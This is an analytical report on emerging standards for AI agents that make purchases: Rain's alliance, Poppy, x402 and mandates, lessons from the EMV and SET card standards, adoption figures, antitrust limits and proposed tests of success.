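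The Linux Foundation hosts open-source software projects, including the Agentic AI Foundation and the x402 Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation had grown to 247 members by August, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). It oversees MCP, a widely used method of connecting AI models to outside software. Ilya Grigorik of Shopify chairs the Agentic AI Foundation's commerce group, and Rahul Bansal of OpenAI is co-chair.

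Shopware, which makes software for online shops, started the Agentic Commerce Alliance. Its name is easy to confuse with that of Rain's group, but it focuses on keeping merchants of all sizes visible to agents. FF News' *Nexi Group Joins Agentic Commerce Alliance* calls it "the world's only open initiative" for this purpose. The Asian association's group is scheduled to make its recommendations to governments in November 2027, according to Electronic Payments International.

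Meta and Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service, announced the Personal Agent Protocol on 6 October 2026. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) names Shopify, Stripe and Walmart among the other developers. The protocol, nicknamed Poppy, lets a company choose what agents may do and lets users choose how much of that to allow. In the hotel example on the protocol's website, any agent can search for rooms, but the user has to sign in before her agent can see her reservations, and she has to approve any booking before the agent makes it.

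Sierra published a draft later in October and added 35 partners. According to PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), by mid-November version 1.0 was out, every Shopify store was publishing a Poppy file automatically, and Meta's agent was looking for that file first on each site it visited. However, the three Shopify stores that PyTorchKR checked on 17 November still had version 0.4 files, which an agent built only for 1.0 could not use. Payments tied to a user's approval are still on the roadmap, so Poppy does not yet compete with mandates.

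PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported on 22 November that rival AI developers were working together on protocols that would let agents communicate with one another. Rain's alliance has no AI developer among its founders, so it would have to persuade these companies from outside.

### Visa and Mastercard are in several of them

Visa and Mastercard are part-owners of EMVCo, and their staff chair the FIDO Alliance's payments group. Each has five people in W3C's payments group. Both are top-tier members of the x402 Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). Visa joined the Agentic AI Foundation on 13 August, five days before Rain announced the alliance. The two networks also work with Ant International on their Know Your Agent project.

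Some of the same people appear in several of these efforts. Jalpesh Chitalia represents Visa in W3C's group and spoke for it when the FIDO Alliance announced its work on agents. Sherri Haymond spoke for Mastercard at the launches of both the x402 Foundation and Rain's alliance. This overlap could help the groups coordinate, since an executive who attends two groups' meetings will notice if they contradict each other. It could also lead the smaller groups to wait for the networks to settle a question elsewhere.

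Stripe supports an even wider range of standards. It wrote the Agentic Commerce Protocol with OpenAI, supports Poppy and is a partner in Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. Dina's *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (2026) describes Visa's protocol as a rival to Poppy. In April 2026, Stripe helped form the foundation for x402, which Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) called one of at least two competing standards for payments between machines. Stripe also developed a competitor to x402, the Machine Payments Protocol, with the blockchain company Tempo.

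It makes sense for a large company to join a standards group, since joining requires only a fee and some staff time, while missing the standard that wins could mean losing a market. A membership list is therefore weak evidence of commitment. Seven of the alliance's 26 founders, including Visa and Mastercard, had already joined the x402 Foundation or had a related foundation join it, and they may assign their best engineers to that group instead.

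### What is left for the alliance

The alliance would do better to standardize what the existing protocols don't cover. Writing another method for signing web requests or another kind of mandate would waste its time.

The Agentic AI Foundation lists five tasks in agentic commerce and finds at least one shared protocol for four of them. It finds none for the fifth, which is giving an agent a limited credential to use in place of the user's card number. Stripe, Visa, Mastercard and American Express each have their own system for this, and nobody has published an open standard that works across networks.

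The alliance's members include Visa, Mastercard and several firms that issue or store such credentials. They could agree on a common way to request a token, set its limit and cancel it, while each network kept issuing its own tokens. A developer would then write the code only once. The networks may resist, because each would have less hold over developers if agents could switch easily between them.

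Testing is less contentious. The Agentic AI Foundation cites research from July 2026 that found 33 vulnerabilities in the protocols of three agentic commerce platforms. The attacks exploited weak checks in the payment process and worked regardless of which AI model was shopping. Faults like these can arise where two protocols interact, and the developers of each may not feel responsible for them. The alliance could test whole purchases, from the user's instruction to the refund, including purchases where a card and a stablecoin wallet share a budget.

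### How chip cards spread in the United States

American Banker compared the alliance to EMV, the chip card standard, which took a long time to catch on in the United States. Europay, Mastercard and Visa published the first specification in the mid-1990s. Chip cards are harder to counterfeit than magnetic stripe cards because a chip produces a new code for each purchase, while a stripe holds the same data every time. Chip cards became normal in much of Europe during the 2000s, but American shops and banks mostly kept using the stripe.

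In August 2011 Visa announced that it would change who paid for counterfeit fraud in American shops, and the other big networks followed. The change took effect on 1 October 2015. Suppose a thief copies the stripe on a woman's card, puts the data on a fake card and spends $500 in a shop:

| Her genuine card | The shop's terminal | Who usually lost the $500 before | Who usually lost it afterwards |
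|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Stripe only | Issuer | Issuer |
| Stripe only | Reads chips | Issuer | Issuer |
| Has a chip | Stripe only | Issuer | Shop, through its acquirer |
| Has a chip | Reads chips | Issuer | Issuer |

A shop with an old terminal could now lose money on fraud that a new terminal would have stopped. Visa counted 392,000 American merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and about 3.1 million in December 2018. The value of counterfeit fraud at merchants that had upgraded fell 76 per cent between those two months.

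That figure leaves out online purchases and shops that had not upgraded. According to the Federal Reserve, in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, but remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, so the total increased. Online shopping was growing anyway, but some criminals evidently switched to remote fraud, which the chip couldn't stop.

Besides the liability change, the theft of about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target in late 2013 made banks and shops much keener to replace the stripe. Because fuel pumps were expensive to upgrade, the networks postponed their deadline from October 2017 to October 2020, and then to April 2021. The last large group of American merchants thus faced the rule about 25 years after the first specification.

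Visa and Mastercard could impose the change because every issuer and acquirer on their networks has agreed to follow their rules. Rain's alliance has not announced any power to shift liability or certify products. A shop could ignore even a good alliance rule for mandates without losing sales or paying more for fraud. Visa or Mastercard would have to add a consequence for ignoring the rule, or the FIDO Alliance would have to certify products that follow it.

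### Why SET failed

A standard can also fail with both card networks behind it. In 1995, Visa and Microsoft were promoting one protocol for card payments on the internet, while Mastercard was working on another with partners including Netscape and IBM. In February 1996 the networks agreed to combine their efforts in Secure Electronic Transaction, or SET, and they published version 1.0 in May 1997. Most of the technology companies that seemed important supported it.

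To use SET, a shopper installed a wallet program on her computer and got a digital certificate from her bank. When she bought an $80 lamp, the wallet created an order for the shop and a payment instruction for the bank. It computed a hash of each, combined the hashes and signed the result. The shop could check that she had approved the order without seeing her card number, and the bank could check the payment without learning what she had bought. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which has separate parts for the shop and the card network, solves much the same problem.

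Very few people used SET. Browsers already had SSL, which encrypts the connection between a shopper and a website and required nothing from the shopper. SSL was less secure than SET, because the shop still received the card number and couldn't tell whether the person typing it was the cardholder. But American law already limited the cardholder's loss to $50, so shoppers had little reason to install a wallet and apply for a certificate. Shops had little reason to buy SET software for the few customers who did. The specification ran to nearly a thousand pages, which made the software expensive to write and hard to make compatible with other companies' products.

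Visa later replaced SET with 3-D Secure, which required much less of the shopper's computer. Merchants also had a reason to adopt it, because the issuer would usually take the loss if an authenticated purchase turned out to be fraudulent.

Mandates have some advantages over SET. A modern phone can create and protect keys by itself, and people already use it to approve payments with a fingerprint. The agent can handle the rest of the technical work. But mandates, like SET, compete with an easy alternative. A restricted card caps the loss and requires no new software from shops. Many users and shops may decide this is good enough, even though the card can't stop an agent from buying shoes in the wrong size.

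The networks could give shops a reason to upgrade by promising that a shop which checks a valid mandate won't pay for the agent's mistakes. The liability change for chip terminals gave shops a similar reason. Somebody else, preferably the agent's operator, would then have to cover the agent's mistakes.

### Do purchases by agents need a single standard?

Zil Bareisis, a director at the research firm Celent, told American Banker that a broad group like the alliance "stands a better chance of becoming adopted" than anything its members do individually. He also argued that the current standards must converge, because a different approach at each provider raises costs and undermines trust.

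A common format lowers costs because the industry has fewer connections to maintain. If 20 agent developers each need separate code for 10 payment providers, that makes 200 connections. With a common format, each company writes only one, for a total of 30.

Bareisis's case for the alliance is weaker than his case for convergence. He compared it with single companies, but it also has to compete for attention with other broad groups. The x402 Foundation, for example, also includes Visa, Mastercard, Circle and Fiserv, along with Google, Amazon's cloud business, Shopify, Stripe and American Express. Broad groups also take longer to agree. Eric Grover, a payments consultant, called consensus among competing networks "notoriously slow and highly political" in Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026). He was talking about EMVCo, whose six owners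 are in the same business, whereas Rain's alliance has 26 founders, some of which would like stablecoins to take business from cards.

Other observers don't expect a single winner. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns merchants against waiting for one protocol to win and says the industry is building a stack of protocols that do different jobs. Visa's Rubail Birwadker said much the same when the x402 Foundation launched. Visa also told investors that it was making its system work with Google's shopping protocol, and Mastercard said it welcomed a range of standards, according to The Stack.

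A stack works well if each job has one protocol, or if the protocols for the same job can be translated into one another. A shop can use Poppy to decide what an agent may do, a signed request to identify it and AP2 to check its mandate without conflict. Problems arise when two protocols do the same job slightly differently. For example, the differences between Visa's and Mastercard's tags could make a shop turn away a legitimate agent. In October 2025, after Google, OpenAI and Visa had launched competing protocols within a few weeks, VentureBeat warned that they might create walled gardens.

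Firms can agree on a protocol and still leave one company in control. In *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, Neely (2026) argues that most customers will accept whatever permissions a service recommends, so the company that sets the defaults in effect sets the standard. Neely was writing about Poppy, but the argument applies equally to the default spending limit in an agent's wallet. A common standard should therefore cover who chooses the defaults as well as how computers exchange them.

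### A $5 trillion forecast and the purchases so far

The usual argument for agreeing now is that AI agents will soon make a large number of purchases. At the alliance's launch, Haymond said the danger was that "innovation outpaces alignment". American Banker cites McKinsey's projection of $3 trillion to $5 trillion in global agentic commerce by 2030. The FIDO Alliance's announcement mentions only the top of that range.

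McKinsey published the forecast in October 2025 and called the figure "orchestrated revenue", a term that covers more than payments by agents. If an agent recommends a pair of shoes and the user pays for them herself, the sale can count even without a mandate or an agent token. The forecast also assumes extremely fast adoption. Online shops worldwide sell roughly $6 trillion to $7 trillion of goods a year, so even $3 trillion would be nearly half of today's total. If agents handled $10 billion of purchases in 2026, an invented and probably generous figure, their sales would have to quadruple every year to reach $3 trillion in 2030.

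Nobody publishes a total for 2026, but some companies and protocols have released figures:

| System | Reported activity | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| x402, 30 days to early April | 75 million payments worth $24.24 million | Whether each payment was a real purchase |
| Alipay's AI Pay, one week in February | Over 120 million payments | Their value |
| Rain, November | Millions of dollars a month | The exact amount |

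The x402 payments averaged 32 cents. At 75 million payments a month, they would total about $290 million a year, roughly one ten-thousandth of the low end of McKinsey's forecast. The payment figures come from Genfinity (2026), a cryptocurrency site that also reports 156,000 payments a week, which is inconsistent with the monthly count. Blockchain payment counts can also include tests and transfers between one person's own wallets. TodayOnChain's *Big Tech Companies Form New x402 Foundation For Agentic AI* says activity peaked in late 2025 and then declined.

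Alipay's figure is far larger. If the average payment had been only $3, agents would have spent $360 million in that one week, more than x402 would carry in a year. Electronic Payments International describes these payments as autonomous. However, Alibaba was running a big New Year promotion for orders through its AI app, so the week may not have been typical. The week's sales still show that people will buy through an AI app in huge numbers if the app is convenient and the offer is good. These purchases were made under the rules of Ant International's Chinese parent, and neither company belongs to the alliance.

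Early services have also scaled back. OpenAI built the Agentic Commerce Protocol around Instant Checkout, which let people buy without leaving ChatGPT. In March 2026, about six months after the launch, it narrowed the service to finding products and left more of the checkout to merchants. It returned to payments in November with ChatGPT Wallet. Sophia Goldberg, Rain's head of payments, told American Banker in August that everyone was asking when the big volume would arrive.

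Payment volume could still rise suddenly, because AI models are improving quickly and a company with hundreds of millions of users can switch on a shopping feature overnight. The forecast is a poor reason to hurry, but today's low volume doesn't mean there will be years to prepare.

### Which rules to write before the volume arrives

Rules are easier to change early, when only a few thousand shops use them. The United States adopted chip cards so late that it had to replace millions of terminals, after years of losses that chips would have prevented. But early rules rely on guesses. SET's designers wrongly guessed that shoppers would install special software to protect their card numbers. If the industry had standardized on Instant Checkout in late 2025, it would have had to start again by the following spring.

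Some rules depend very little on how people end up shopping. A mark showing that an agent made the payment will be useful whether agents buy groceries or web pages. So will a clear statement of whether 30000 means dollars or cents, and a time limit for refusing a stolen key. These rules are also expensive to add later, because every shop, processor and issuer has to update its software to pass the information on. EMVCo would do well to bring forward its indicator for agent payments.

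Rules about how agents behave can wait for evidence, because nobody yet knows how often agents misread requests in real purchases, how many approval messages people will tolerate, or which categories of goods they want to restrict. Any common rule on these points should be scheduled for review, perhaps after the first million purchases made under it, and the companies involved should publish what went wrong.

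Poppy is a small example of the problems caused by moving fast. Because Shopify published the files automatically, a version change could affect a huge number of stores within weeks. Any early standard needs a rule that agents must accept the old version for a fixed period, which could have prevented much of the trouble here.

### What competition law allows

Visa and Mastercard are rivals, and so are several of the alliance's smaller members. Competition law limits what rivals can agree on when they write rules together.

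American courts usually weigh the benefits of a joint technical standard against any harm to competition, and most standards pass. But agreements between rivals on prices are illegal whatever benefits they claim. The alliance's members could therefore agree fairly safely on the format of a mandate, but they could not agree on the fee that issuers earn from agents' purchases or on a minimum price for checking a mandate.

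The way members adopt a standard can also expose them to antitrust claims. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, decided in 1988, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote against plastic pipe. The association's rules allowed this, but the Supreme Court held that the steel companies could still face an antitrust claim. A vote by card companies to exclude direct stablecoin payments from a common standard would raise a similar problem. A shared list of suspicious shops would too, if members agreed to refuse every shop on it and gave the shops no way to appeal.

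In 2022, the Federal Trade Commission accused Mastercard of using its payment tokens to keep online debit payments away from competing networks. Those networks needed Mastercard to convert the tokens back into card numbers, and it refused. The settlement requires Mastercard to supply the numbers. A standard for agent tokens could recreate the problem unless it lets competing networks convert those tokens too.

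The liability change for chip cards also led to a lawsuit in 2016, when small merchants accused Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover of conspiring to impose it on the same day. If one network had kept the old rule, shops could have steered customers towards its cards. The networks denied wrongdoing, and Visa and Mastercard agreed in 2025 to pay just under $200 million to settle. The alliance has no power over liability, which weakens its rules but may also keep its members out of court. It would be safer for the alliance to publish test results and for each network to decide separately which losses to cover.

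European guidelines are more explicit about what protects a standards group. Participation should be open to all the competitors the standard affects, and the procedure should be transparent. Companies should remain free to ignore the standard, and outsiders should be able to use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. An American law from 2004 limits the damages a standards body can face if it notifies the government and runs an open, balanced process, but the law doesn't protect the companies that take part. The alliance can't show that it meets any of these conditions until it publishes its rules.

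### How to tell whether it is working

| Test | What would pass | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Published charter | Voting rules, entry terms and a patent policy | A mission statement |
| Open specification | A document anyone can use without joining or paying | A members-only draft |
| Independent interoperability tests | Results from an outside tester, including failures | A demonstration staged by members |
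| Adoption by outsiders | Real purchases by companies with no seat | Statements of support |

The charter should come first, and it shouldn't take long. The alliance had not published one by early December, and August 2027, the alliance's first anniversary, would be a generous deadline. It will matter how many votes it takes to pass a rule and whether Visa, Mastercard or Rain can block one alone. The patent policy also matters, because a free specification can become expensive if a member later demands royalties from everyone who uses it.

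The alliance could publish an open specification without inventing its own protocol. It could choose a short list of limits from AP2, define exactly how a card issuer and a stablecoin wallet should interpret each one, and offer the result to the FIDO Alliance. A developer outside the group should be able to build a working product from the document without a member's help.

An outside laboratory could test all 120 combinations of five agents, four payment methods and six shops. In each, it would make a valid purchase, attempt one that breaks the user's limits, then cancel the permission and try to buy again. The alliance should publish the results by company and repeat the tests after major updates. Members will dislike seeing their names beside failures, but shops need the names to know which agents they can safely accept.

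Adoption is the hardest to measure, because Visa and Mastercard are members and nearly every card purchase outside China involves one of them or one of a few competitors. Counting purchases that involve a member would make almost any rule look successful. A better measure would be the number of nonmember agent developers, issuers and shops that follow the rules, along with the number of purchases they complete. Good signs would include a large bank declining a payment because the shared record shows the budget has run out, or an AI developer building the alliance's limits into its agent without a special deal with a network.
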